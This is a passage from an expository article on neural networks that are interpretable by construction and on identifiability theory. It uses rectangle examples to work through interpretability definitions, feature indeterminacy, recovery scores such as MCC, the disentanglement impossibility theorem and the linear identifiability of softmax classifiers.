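# Neural Networks Interpretable by Construction, and the Identifiability Theory Behind Them

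## What makes a network interpretable by construction

A neural network is interpretable by construction if its designers make the explanation of an output part of the computation that produces it. The usual alternative is to train a network for accuracy alone and analyse it afterwards. In both cases, the explanation refers to internal quantities that the network learned in training, and very different sets of these quantities may fit the same data equally well. Identifiability theory studies when the data and the constraints on a model leave only one possible set, up to harmless changes such as reordering.

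### Networks, representations and features

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error over a set of examples. A network's representation of an input is the vector it computes internally for that input. A feature is one component of that vector, or one direction in it, that stands or should stand for one property of the input. An encoder maps data to features, and a decoder maps features back to data or to some other output.

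Suppose the data are 64 by 64 pixel pictures, each showing one upright black rectangle in the centre of a white field. The rectangle's width w and height h are latent variables, because they generate the pictures but the data contain only pixels. An encoder compresses the 4,096 pixel values into two features. One decoder redraws the picture from these features, so the encoder must preserve both dimensions, and a second decoder computes the perimeter. If the two features happen to equal w and h, the second decoder needs only the formula y = 2w + 2h. For a rectangle 3 units wide and 4 high, it returns 14, and the formula shows that the width contributed 6 and the height 8.

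### Built-in and post hoc interpretability

Large networks rarely have such a formula. Post hoc interpretability methods explain a network by analysing it after training. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect an output, and a surrogate is a simple model fitted to the predictions of a complicated one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the internal values of the first from a few learned components, usually with some error.

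*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-interpretable network as one that delivers its explanation together with its prediction, with no external explainer. It treats "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a causal test, which requires the interpretable parts to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. In the rectangle network, for example, raising the width feature from 3 to 5 raises the perimeter from 14 to 18. A surrogate fails this test because editing its coefficients doesn't change the original network.

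The causal test is the more useful of the two, but it requires already knowing which parts are interpretable. Ordinary neurons also lie on the path, and researchers who interpret networks post hoc intervene on them too. Some mixed designs send part of the information through readable features and the rest through an unrestricted side channel. Gao and colleagues count these as built-in designs that give up some fidelity for performance.

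Rudin (2018) makes a well-known case for building interpretability into models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She uses "black box" to mean a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. Her central argument is that an explanation matching the black box everywhere would be the same function, so the black box could be discarded. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its user may not know where. The argument does not establish how often a given explanation fails, or whether it fails on cases that matter.

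Rudin's second argument applies even when two models agree on every prediction, because they can still use different features. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin concludes that ProPublica had no grounds to assume that COMPAS used the same features as the linear model.

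Rudin argues that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is largely a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts recidivism as accurately as COMPAS. Both cases use structured data, whose columns have meaning before training, and she limits her strongest claims to such data. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. A network trained on pixels or text is harder to make interpretable because it has to find its own features.

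Rudin describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form", and adds that no single definition can serve every domain. Two years earlier, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had complained that authors used the word to mean several different things. He distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and operation has an intuitive explanation. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. Linear models have it because their training provably converges to a unique solution, which cannot be proved for deep networks.

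A model can have one of these properties without the others. A deep decision tree or a linear model with many inputs may be harder to simulate than a compact neural network, so Lipton denies that any family of models is inherently interpretable. He also warns against trusting weights just because they look intuitive. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Lipton is more favorable than Rudin to post hoc explanation, which he thinks can convey useful information without revealing the mechanism, just as people explain their own decisions without access to the workings of their brains.

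### Two formal accounts

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, replace the informal notions with an equation. Let m be the model, u the user's own way of inferring the answer, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable for that user if

τ(m(x)) = u(τ(x)) for every input x.

Translating the input and working out the answer by hand must give the same result as running the model and translating its answer. In the rectangle example, the user reads the decoder's two inputs as width and height, applies the schoolbook rule and gets 14, as the decoder does.

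In principle, any function satisfies the definition for some user and some translation, and a model that satisfies it on part of its inputs is partially interpretable. The definition is hard to check because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size. A picture of only 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 versions. Barbiero and colleagues therefore use a small set of concepts for the check. They prove that it can avoid the full exponential table if and only if the concepts are fewer than the raw inputs but still carry everything relevant to the task, and the translation is sound, meaning that each concept is translated to one that picks out the same objects. For example, a sound translation can take "red" to the Latin "rubrum" but not to "unum", which means "one".

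In this design, an encoder compresses inputs into concepts. It discards irrelevant variation, so that a rotated zero is still a zero, and keeps what the task needs. An alignment step then matches the concepts to the user's vocabulary. The predictor combines the concepts through simple functions, each with few inputs, because the user's table for a function grows with every input. If the predictor's parameters change with the model's input, the model can select them from a fixed, finite memory, so that users can still inspect the possible behaviours.

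*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, starts instead by describing the user as someone with a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each concept applies, and limited time to reason. From this description it derives three symmetries, which are properties that must still hold after certain transformations.

Their Symmetry I concerns meaning. Any change to an input that raises the user's score for a concept must also raise the model's score for it. The amount is free, since units are a convention. Symmetry II ties the output to the concepts: a change that leaves every concept score alone must leave the output alone. This forces the architecture into the form f(z) = f(c₁(z), …, cₗ(z)), a function of the concept scores and nothing else. Symmetry III limits how the model may combine concepts, and it does so by naming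 a transformation that must leave the permitted functions unchanged. For a user who can follow only linear formulas, the transformation is averaging:

f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)].

Every linear function passes this test, including the perimeter formula 2w + 2h. The function c² fails because it produces an extra δ² term. The area formula w × h also fails, although most people find area no harder than perimeter. Interpretability here is always relative to a stated user, so a user who finds area no harder would choose a different family of functions.

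Designers can penalise violations of the symmetries in the loss, or build the symmetries into the architecture. In controlled experiments, Barbiero and colleagues found that penalties enforce the symmetries only approximately and only on the kind of data used in training, while an architectural constraint holds for all inputs. The claim about all inputs needs qualifying for Symmetry I, where the proposed architecture takes pairs of examples that a person has ranked and solves for a direction in the representation along which the higher-ranked example scores higher. This guarantees the order of those pairs if they are linearly independent, but on new inputs the order holds only to the extent that the person's judgement follows a straight line in the representation.

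Symmetry II also gives a score for existing networks, from 0 when a network depends fully on the stated concepts to 1 when it doesn't depend on them at all. The same team prompted Qwen2.5, a language model, to write out its reasoning with its answers and measured scores above 0.8. By this measure, a prediction can depend little on the explanation that appears alongside it, which is a reason not to define built-in interpretability only by when the explanation is produced.

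The 2026 paper by Barbiero and colleagues revives the dispute over accuracy. Concepts computed from an input cannot carry more information about the answer than the input does, so a model restricted to them may be less accurate. Barbiero and colleagues propose adding an unrestricted term, the residual, and training it so that it cannot disturb the concept-based part. They therefore call the trade-off an artefact of design, and they report results from language models as evidence. Their wording is stronger than the construction allows. With the residual on, a change in the input can change the output even if the concepts stay fixed, so Symmetry II holds strictly only for the concept-based part with the residual off.

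### Readable, unique, meaningful

Discussions of interpretable networks often conflate three requirements. A person should be able to follow the computation from the features to the output. The features should be unique, meaning that the data and the network's design allow no other set. And the features should mean something to people.

A network can be readable without its parts being meaningful. Ji and colleagues warn that a network with an explicit slot for each feature's contribution can still fill those slots with spurious correlations or with values that depend on complicated interactions. A familiar name such as "red" also does not guarantee that an output tracks the concept it names. In one test for the 2026 paper, the researchers coloured a handwritten digit in steadily deeper reds and had three vision-language models, which handle images and text together, rank the results. The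 models departed from the true order in many comparisons, and the answers of two of them could depend on which image was on the left. One of those two, Moondream2, had the correct order in its encoder even though its output did not follow it. Matching each image to the nearest of a series of sorted examples recovered the ranking perfectly.

Uniqueness fails more quietly, and the rectangles are enough to show how. Let a second network have the features

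p = 0.6w + 0.8h and q = 0.8w − 0.6h.

Mixing the features loses no information, since w = 0.6p + 0.8q and h = 0.8p − 0.6q. The decoder that redraws the picture can undo the mixing in its first step. The perimeter decoder becomes y = 2.8p + 0.4q. Like the original formula, this is a weighted sum of two features, and it is no harder to read. For the rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, p is 5 and q is 0, so the output is again 14.

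The explanations differ, however. In the original network, the width contributed 6 and the height 8. In the second, p contributed all 14 and q contributed nothing. Each explanation is exactly faithful to its own network, so Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations applies to neither. Both networks also pass the causal test, because changing p changes the output. Rotating the pair of features through any other angle would give another mixture that works equally well.

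Requiring features to have an easily understood meaning does not single out w and h either. The features w + h and w − h are also easy to understand, since they are half the perimeter and the excess of width over height. Rejecting p and q because they have no everyday names would therefore still leave more than one possible pair of features.

In their 2025 paper, Barbiero and colleagues describe a related case in which two concepts exchange meanings. A feature read as "one" responds to zeros and a feature read as "zero" responds to ones, yet the model and the user still agree on whether the number is even. The same exchange is possible with the rectangles. If a user reads the height feature as width and the width feature as height, the perimeter still comes out right, because swapping height and width doesn't change it. The user therefore can't detect the error by checking whether the answers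 agree, and Barbiero and colleagues conclude that choosing the right translation requires additional information.

A person's judgements can supply it. If someone ranks rectangles by width, Symmetry I excludes p as a candidate for that name: going from 3 by 4 to 4 by 2 makes the rectangle wider, while p falls from 5 to 4. But this requires a name for each feature and judgements to go with it, and features are often learned from data because nobody has a list of them. When features emerge without labels, each new version of a model may bring an entirely different set that has to be named again, as the 2026 paper observes of post hoc methods. More pictures of rectangles would not help, since the rival networks agree on every possible picture. Excluding p and q without labels requires assumptions about how w and h vary, or limits on what the encoder and decoder may compute.

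## What identifiability means and what it leaves open

Two networks can give the same output for every possible picture of a rectangle and still have different features. Statisticians faced the same problem long before neural networks, when they fitted models in which several parameter values were equally good. They call a model identifiable if this cannot happen.

### The classical definition

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, the model is identifiable if different settings always produce different distributions of the data. If P_θ is the distribution for the setting θ, the condition is

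P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

Their simplest example is a coin whose only parameter is the probability of heads. This model is identifiable because infinitely many tosses would reveal that probability exactly. They then replace the coin with a computer program that draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Heads comes up about 69 per cent of the time both with μ = 1 and σ = 2 and with μ = 2 and σ = 4, so no number of tosses can distinguish these settings. Fixing σ at 1 makes the model identifiable without any new data.

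The strict definition is too demanding for most models with hidden parts, so theorists usually relax it. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) replaces the equality of parameters with an equivalence relation:

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ ~ θ₂,

where θ₁ ~ θ₂ means that the two settings differ only by a permitted transformation. The simulated coin is identifiable up to multiplying μ and σ by the same positive number. The permitted transformations normally form a group, which means that any of them can be undone and that applying two in a row gives another permitted one. Without this property, model A could match B and B could match C while A failed to match C.

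### Parameters, function and representation

A very small neural network shows what there is to identify. It has one input x, one hidden neuron and the output

y = a · max(0, wx).

The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU. It passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The network's only hidden feature is max(0, wx). Here are three settings of its two parameters:

| w | a | Feature at x = 1 | Feature at x = 2 | y at x = 1 | y at x = 2 |
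|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

For negative x, the feature and the output are zero in every row. Observing y for all x therefore determines the function, which is 6x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. It doesn't fully determine the parameters, because any positive w gives the same function if aw = 6. The hidden feature is the same in all three rows except for its scale. The scale factor must be positive. If w = −2 and a = −3, the product is still 6, but the function changes because the neuron now responds to negative inputs.

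The function, the parameters and the representation are therefore three different things to identify. The two rectangle networks compute the same function, the perimeter, but their representations differ by more than scale. Networks with different parameters can also have identical features in a given layer, for instance if they differ only in the scale of a neuron in another layer. Someone interpreting features needs the representation to be identifiable and can usually ignore the individual weights.

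The rescaling works in ReLU networks of any size. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant term) by a positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the output unchanged, because max(0, λt) = λ · max(0, t). Reordering the neurons within a hidden layer also leaves the output unchanged. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units has a whole region of parameter settings that the function determines up to rescaling and reordering. The one-neuron network is too narrow for the theorem, but the calculation above settles that case directly.

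The "most" in their title refers to architectures. Within one architecture, the parameters can have further freedom in other regions, and Grillo and Montúfar construct such a region in which no neuron can be removed without changing the function. Pruning a network to its smallest size therefore does not guarantee unique parameters.

The two rectangle features can be rotated because they go straight into weighted sums, which can absorb any linear mixing. ReLU features usually cannot be rotated because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons before it and unmixing them afterwards generally changes the result. The ReLU theorem applies only to pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function on all inputs, and separately trained networks may not, even if both fit the training data.

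### How much the features may differ

A model's indeterminacy is the set of changes that the data cannot rule out. A smaller set means a stronger guarantee. The table below lists the usual guarantees from weak to strong, for rectangles that now also vary in grey level g.

| Features are unique up to | Permitted change | Features that could take the place of w, h and g |
|---|---|---|
| an invertible map | any change that can be undone | w + h³, h + g³, g |
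| a linear map | invertible weighted sums, often plus a constant | w + h, h + g, 2g |
| a rotation | turns, usually also reflections and shifts | 0.6w + 0.8h, 0.8w − 0.6h, g |
| blocks | any invertible mixing inside a block | w + h³, h, and separately g³ |
| reordering and rescaling | swaps, and multiplication by a non-zero number | 5g, −2w, 3h |

If features are unique only up to an invertible map, a reader can conclude that the representation as a whole contains the right information. Some function of the features recovers a factor such as width, but that function may be complicated, and none of the individual features has to be meaningful.

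A linear map preserves straight lines. Each latent variable is a weighted sum of the features, so adding one unit of height moves the representation by the same vector wherever it starts. Someone with some labelled examples could find the direction for height by linear regression. Distances are still unreliable, because a linear map can stretch one direction far more than another.

If a representation is unique up to rotation, its distances and angles can also be trusted. Two pictures that are close together in the representation are close in their latent variables, so nearest neighbours and clusters are meaningful. The individual axes still have no meaning, which was the problem with the features p and q in the rectangle network.

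A block guarantee separates groups of latent variables. In the example, two features concern only size and one concerns only grey level. The guarantee lets a reader name the blocks and change the grey level without changing the size, but not interpret the two size features individually. Block guarantees have no clear place in the ranking. A guarantee up to rotation doesn't imply a block guarantee, because a rotation can mix size with grey level, and a block guarantee doesn't imply a guarantee up to rotation, because mixing inside a block can distort distances.

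Each feature corresponds to one latent variable only when the features are identified up to reordering and rescaling. The reader still has to find out which variable it is and whether the feature rises or falls as that variable increases. Because the units are arbitrary, a value of 6 on one feature and 2 on another doesn't mean that the first property is more strongly present. A slightly weaker version allows a separate continuous invertible function for each feature, such as w³ in place of w. The feature then still orders rectangles by width, perhaps in reverse, but equal steps in the feature no longer mean equal steps in width.

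Whether a remaining indeterminacy matters depends on the task. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, call a task identifiable if its result is the same for all solutions that fit the data equally well. Finding the most similar picture is identifiable under rotation, but dividing the perimeter into contributions is not, because the two rectangle networks divide it differently. Reordering or rescaling the features does not change the contributions. If the feature is 3w instead of w, for example, its weight falls from 2 to 2/3, so the width contributes as much as before.

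Xi and Bloem-Reddy also prove where indeterminacy comes from when the decoder never sends two latent points to the same output. A transformation of the latent variables is undetectable exactly when the decoder can compensate for it while staying within its permitted family and the transformed variables still have a permitted distribution. Suppose that the decoder is linear and that two latent variables are spread evenly over a square centred on zero. Every invertible linear map meets the first condition. Many rearrangements of the square meet the second, such as cutting it into equal strips and swapping them. Only eight transformations meet both. These are the quarter turns and reflections that map the square onto itself, and they only swap the variables or reverse their signs. If the distribution were Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, all rotations would also meet both conditions.

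The theorem implies that designers can restrict the decoder or the distribution of the latent variables, and that modest restrictions on both may together achieve what neither achieves alone. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a model strongly identifiable if only the identity passes both tests. Most guarantees for neural networks are weaker.

### Stable features and correct features

So far, "unique" has meant either that repeated training gives the same features or that these features match the latent variables behind the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate the two claims in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. They allow for a bounded error because exact agreement is unrealistic for large networks.

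Let f_θ be the encoder with parameters θ, and consider all settings that minimise the expected loss, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution. Let H be a group of permitted transformations, such as rotations. The representation is statistically near-identifiable up to H, with error ε, if for every two minimisers θ and θ′ some h in H gives

‖f_θ(x) − h(f_θ′(x))‖ ≤ ε for all x.

The bars denote distance, and "all" means all inputs except a set of probability zero. The same h has to work for all of these inputs. Setting ε = 0 gives plain statistical identifiability. The classical definition requires the models to have equal distributions, while this one requires them to have equally minimal losses, so it also applies to networks that do not model a probability distribution.

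Structural near-identifiability compares each solution with a target. Let u(x) be the value of the latent variables that best accounts for the observation x. Every minimiser θ must then have some h in H with

‖h(f_θ(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε for all x.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two representations close to the true representation are close to each other. If each is within 0.1 of the true representation after a rotation, they are within 0.2 of each other after a suitable rotation. If the transformations stretch distances, the bound grows with the stretching.

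The size of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the range of the features. An error of 0.1 is negligible if the features range from 0 to 100, but it is as large as the whole range if they run from 0 to 0.1. In their experiments, Nelson and colleagues divide the error by the diameter of the representation. They report average errors, although the definition limits the worst-case error.

Statistical identifiability does not imply structural identifiability. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with linear regression on data that do not follow a line. If y = x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is y = x − 1/6. Everyone who fits a line to enough data gets this answer, but it is wrong. At x = 0, for example, it predicts −1/6 instead of 0. The fits agree as much because they are restricted to lines as because of the data.

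The same thing can happen to features. Suppose w and h vary equally widely and wide rectangles tend to be tall. A designer removes the freedom to rotate by requiring the first feature to point in the direction of greatest variation, with the second at right angles to it. The features are now unique up to scale and sign, and every training run returns w + h and w − h, neither of which is the width or the height. Agreement between runs is evidence that the constraints are strong enough to select one answer. That answer can still be wrong if the constraints are not true of the process that generated the data, and repeated training does not test whether they are.

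Calling w + h "wrong" also presupposes that w and h are the real latent variables. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that talk of recovering the truth requires a philosophical position on whether latent variables are real, as well as the assumption that the model contains the true process. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a resistor whose state is described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and Ohm's law then gives the voltage from the current, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. Structural identifiability is always relative to a chosen description of the process, so a feature that tracks voltage and a representation that contains only temperature and current are both correct.

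### Infinite data, finite data and training

Both definitions concern exact minimisers of a loss averaged over the whole data distribution. Real training uses a finite sample and may not reach a minimum. Nelson and colleagues address neither complication. Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe identifiability as an asymptotic property that finite data cannot attain, though they note that it is needed for the usual proofs that an estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate.

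*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) distinguishes three properties for network parameters, each stronger than the last. Identifiability means that equal outputs imply equal parameters, up to the known invariances. Inverse stability means that nearly equal outputs imply nearly equal parameters. Stable recovery means that an algorithm finds approximately the right parameters from noisy outputs, with a guarantee on its accuracy.

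The simulated coin, with σ fixed at 1, shows that identifiability may be of little use in practice. Its μ is identifiable, so μ = 4 and μ = 5 give different probabilities of heads. But tails comes up about once in 32,000 tosses when μ = 4 and once in 3.5 million when μ = 5, so 1,000 tosses will probably all be heads in either case. In this range, a tiny error in the observed frequency of heads corresponds to a large error in μ.

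Whether the parameters can be identified also depends on which inputs are observed. In the network y = a · max(0, wx) with w positive, the output is zero at x = −1 and x = −2, so observations there don't constrain the product aw. A single observation of y = 6 at x = 1 gives aw = 6. For deep ReLU networks, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues derive conditions that a computer can check for whether a given finite list of inputs determines the parameters. These conditions are local, meaning they rule out only alternative parameter settings close to the one being tested.

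Optimisation can fail even with perfect data. Suppose all training inputs are positive and training starts with a negative w. The neuron outputs zero on every example, and small changes to either parameter leave the loss unchanged, so gradient-based training never updates them. All minimisers satisfy aw = 6, but this run doesn't reach one. So a model may be identifiable even if two runs learn different features. Agreement between runs doesn't prove identifiability either, because runs with the same starting point and order of examples can agree for that reason alone. As Hyvärinen and colleagues stress, identifiability is a property of the model, not of any method of estimating it.

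### Scoring recovery

To test a guarantee, researchers usually generate data from known latent variables, train a network on the data without showing it those variables, and then compare the network's features with the variables. The comparison has to ignore differences that the theorem allows and penalise all others.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the standard score for identifiability up to reordering and rescaling. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) defines it by first computing the absolute correlation between every latent variable and every learned feature. The next step pairs each latent variable with a different feature so that the sum of the paired correlations is as large as possible, and the MCC is the average of those correlations. Taking absolute values removes the effect of reversed signs, correlation is unaffected by scale,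 and the pairing removes the effect of order.

Take the mixed rectangle features p = 0.6w + 0.8h and q = 0.8w − 0.6h, and let w and h be uncorrelated and equally variable. The absolute correlations are:

| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| h | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Pairing w with p and h with q gives an average of 0.6, and the other pairing gives 0.8, so the MCC is 0.8. The features 5h and −2w would score 1. Both p and q are thorough mixtures of w and h, even though 0.8 may sound like substantial success. When two latent variables are uncorrelated and equally variable, even the worst rotation, 45 degrees, scores 0.71.

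Linear R² tests a weaker guarantee. It is the share of the variation in the latent variables that a weighted sum of all the features can predict. The mixed features score 1 because weighted sums of p and q return w and h exactly. That score is correct if the theorem guarantees uniqueness up to a linear map, but misleading if it guarantees separate features. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure (2026)* accordingly reports MCC for the recovery of individual latent variables and R² for the recovery of a subspace. For a block, researchers can compute R² for the block's latent variables alone. A high value shows that the information is present in the representation, but not that it is separate from the rest.

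Both scores can mislead in other ways. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis? (2025)* warns that when the latent variables influence one another, a high score of either kind does not prove the promised separation. Joshi and colleagues measured the problem with artificial encoders whose true quality they knew in advance, so training could not have caused any failure. They prove that the MCC of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the latent variables become perfectly correlated. For the rectangle features p and q, the MCC is 0.84 when the correlation between width and height is 0.9, and 0.96 when it is 0.99, although the encoder is the same.

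The MCC can also stay high when features are missing. In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues kept only one of ten independent latent variables and still obtained an MCC of 1, because their calculation averaged over matched pairs only. R² correctly fell to about one tenth. Conversely, the MCC can be too low when several features jointly represent one variable. An encoder might store an angle as its sine and cosine, which together determine the angle, but the MCC counts only one of them.

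Joshi and colleagues obtained an MCC of 0.83 from pure noise when they used as many features as latent variables and only two samples per feature, because the matching step selects chance correlations. They advise distrusting the MCC once the number of features reaches a tenth of the number of samples, but that ratio is a rough guide at best. Their own approximation for the score of noise, √(2 log m / n) for m features and n samples, gives only about 0.11 for 500 features and 1,000 samples, even though that is also two samples per feature. A safer check, which they also recommend, is to score a random representation of the same size on the same number of samples and report the result next to the trained network's MCC.

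## What ordinary training does and does not determine

A network can learn from unlabelled data by reproducing them, or from labelled examples by predicting the labels. Language models also learn by prediction, with each word of a text serving as the label for the words before it. Reproducing the data leaves the features almost completely undetermined, even if the designer knows that the latent variables are independent. Prediction determines the features of the last layer up to a linear map if there are enough different labels.

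### Independent features are not unique

Two latent variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Suppose that the width w and height h of the rectangles are independent and follow a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, with each measured from its average in units of its own spread. Their joint density is proportional to

exp(−(w² + h²)/2),

so it depends only on the distance of the point (w, h) from the origin. A rotation preserves this distance. The mixed features p = 0.6w + 0.8h and q = 0.8w − 0.6h satisfy p² + q² = w² + h², so they are independent standard Gaussians as well. Since a decoder can undo the mixing, both models produce the same pictures equally often, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

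If the decoder can only form weighted sums, this problem is confined to Gaussian variables. A flexible decoder makes it general, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999). They used a construction by the statistician Georges Darmois that turns any two continuous observed quantities X₁ and X₂ into independent features:

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

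y₁ is the rank of x₁ among all observations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and y₂ is the rank of x₂ among observations with the same x₁, on the same scale. Such ranks are always uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Since y₂ has the same distribution for every value of x₁, it contains no information about x₁, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. The construction never uses the true latent variables.

For example, let w and h be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observations be x₁ = w + h and x₂ = h. As long as w + h is at most 1, the construction gives

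y₁ = (w + h)²/2 and y₂ = h/(w + h).

(Larger rectangles have similar formulas.) The feature y₁ depends only on the rectangle's size, and y₂ depends mostly on its shape. If h stays at 0.2 and w grows from 0.3 to 0.6, y₁ rises from 0.125 to 0.32 and y₂ falls from 0.4 to 0.25, so changing only the width changes both features. In this example, starting the construction with x₂ instead returns h and w. The two features in each pair are independent and uniform, so a test of independence can't distinguish the pairs.

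### The impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a general theorem. A representation is disentangled, in the sense they use, if a change in one latent variable changes only one feature. Let z be a vector of two or more independent latent variables with a density. The theorem states that infinitely many invertible functions f have these two properties:

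- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every component of f(z) depends on every component of z, almost everywhere.

A decoder that starts by undoing f generates the same data from f(z) as the original decoder does from z. If a representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z), and unlabelled data can't show which is the real set of latent variables.

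Such functions are easy to build. If w and h are again uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to the Gaussian value of the same rank, rotate the pair, and convert back to ranks. With the rotation used for p and q, the rectangle with w = 0.50 and h = 0.84 becomes roughly (0, 1), then (0.8, −0.6), and finally (0.79, 0.27). The new pair is independent and uniform, like the old one. A flexible neural network as the decoder therefore leaves infinitely many rearrangements undetectable, whereas the linear decoder in the previous section left only eight linear rearrangements of a square.

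The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that the theorem doesn't assume. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same team, accepts that such structure may lead some models to converge naturally to the correct solution. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. These preferences must select a solution, and that solution must be correct for the kind of data used.

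Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders to test how well existing methods disentangle features. The encoder of such a network maps each input to a Gaussian distribution over feature values, and the decoder rebuilds the input from a sample from that distribution. A penalty in the loss keeps these distributions close to a chosen one, normally one with independent components. The team compared six variants proposed for disentanglement, each at six penalty strengths on seven image data sets, with 50 random seeds for every combination. A seed fixes the starting weights and the other random choices in training. The data sets include the true factors behind each image, so the team could score every model on six measures of disentanglement.

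On average, the choice of variant explained 37 per cent of the variation in the scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. With a good seed, a model with a badly chosen penalty often outscored one that had a well-chosen penalty but a bad seed.

Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free scores had no consistent relation to disentanglement. When only the seed changed, the settings that had scored best on a data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent when the settings were used on a randomly chosen data set, and to 54.9 per cent when the measure of disentanglement was also chosen at random. All six measures need either many examples with known factors or access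 to the process that generated the pictures, so someone who has only unlabelled pictures can't compute them.

The penalties also worked less well than intended. They generally made the components of points drawn from the clouds uncorrelated, but users normally take the centre of each cloud as the representation. For most variants, the components of the centres became more correlated as the penalty grew.

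The differences between seeds are expected if the data and the loss don't determine the features. They don't prove that this was the cause, because runs that stop short of the minimum would also differ. All six methods were variants of one design, so the experiment provides little evidence about approaches that use time, groups of related examples or partial labels, which the team recommends exploring.

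### Why predicting labels is more informative

Classifiers and language models usually end in the same way. Let f(x) be the vector of M features that the last layer computes for the input x. The output layer has one weight vector g(y) for each label y. The score of a label is the dot product f(x)·g(y), which is a weighted sum of the features, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

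p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the probabilities largely determine the features in this family of models. In the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which belong to it, x is the text so far and y is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

Suppose that another network, with features f′ and weight vectors g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for all inputs and labels. Choose a reference label y₀ and divide the probability of y by the probability of y₀. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms gives

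ln [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x).

The left-hand side, the log-odds of y against y₀, is the same for both networks, and so the right-hand sides must match:

(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).

Each label other than y₀ supplies one such equation. Choose M of them, and let the difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) be the columns of a square matrix L and the vectors g′(y) − g′(y₀) the columns of L′. The M equations then become

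Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x),

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. If L is invertible, it follows that

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A contains only weight vectors, so it is the same for every input. It is invertible if L′ is also invertible. The features of the two networks therefore differ only by a linear map, however complicated the earlier layers are.

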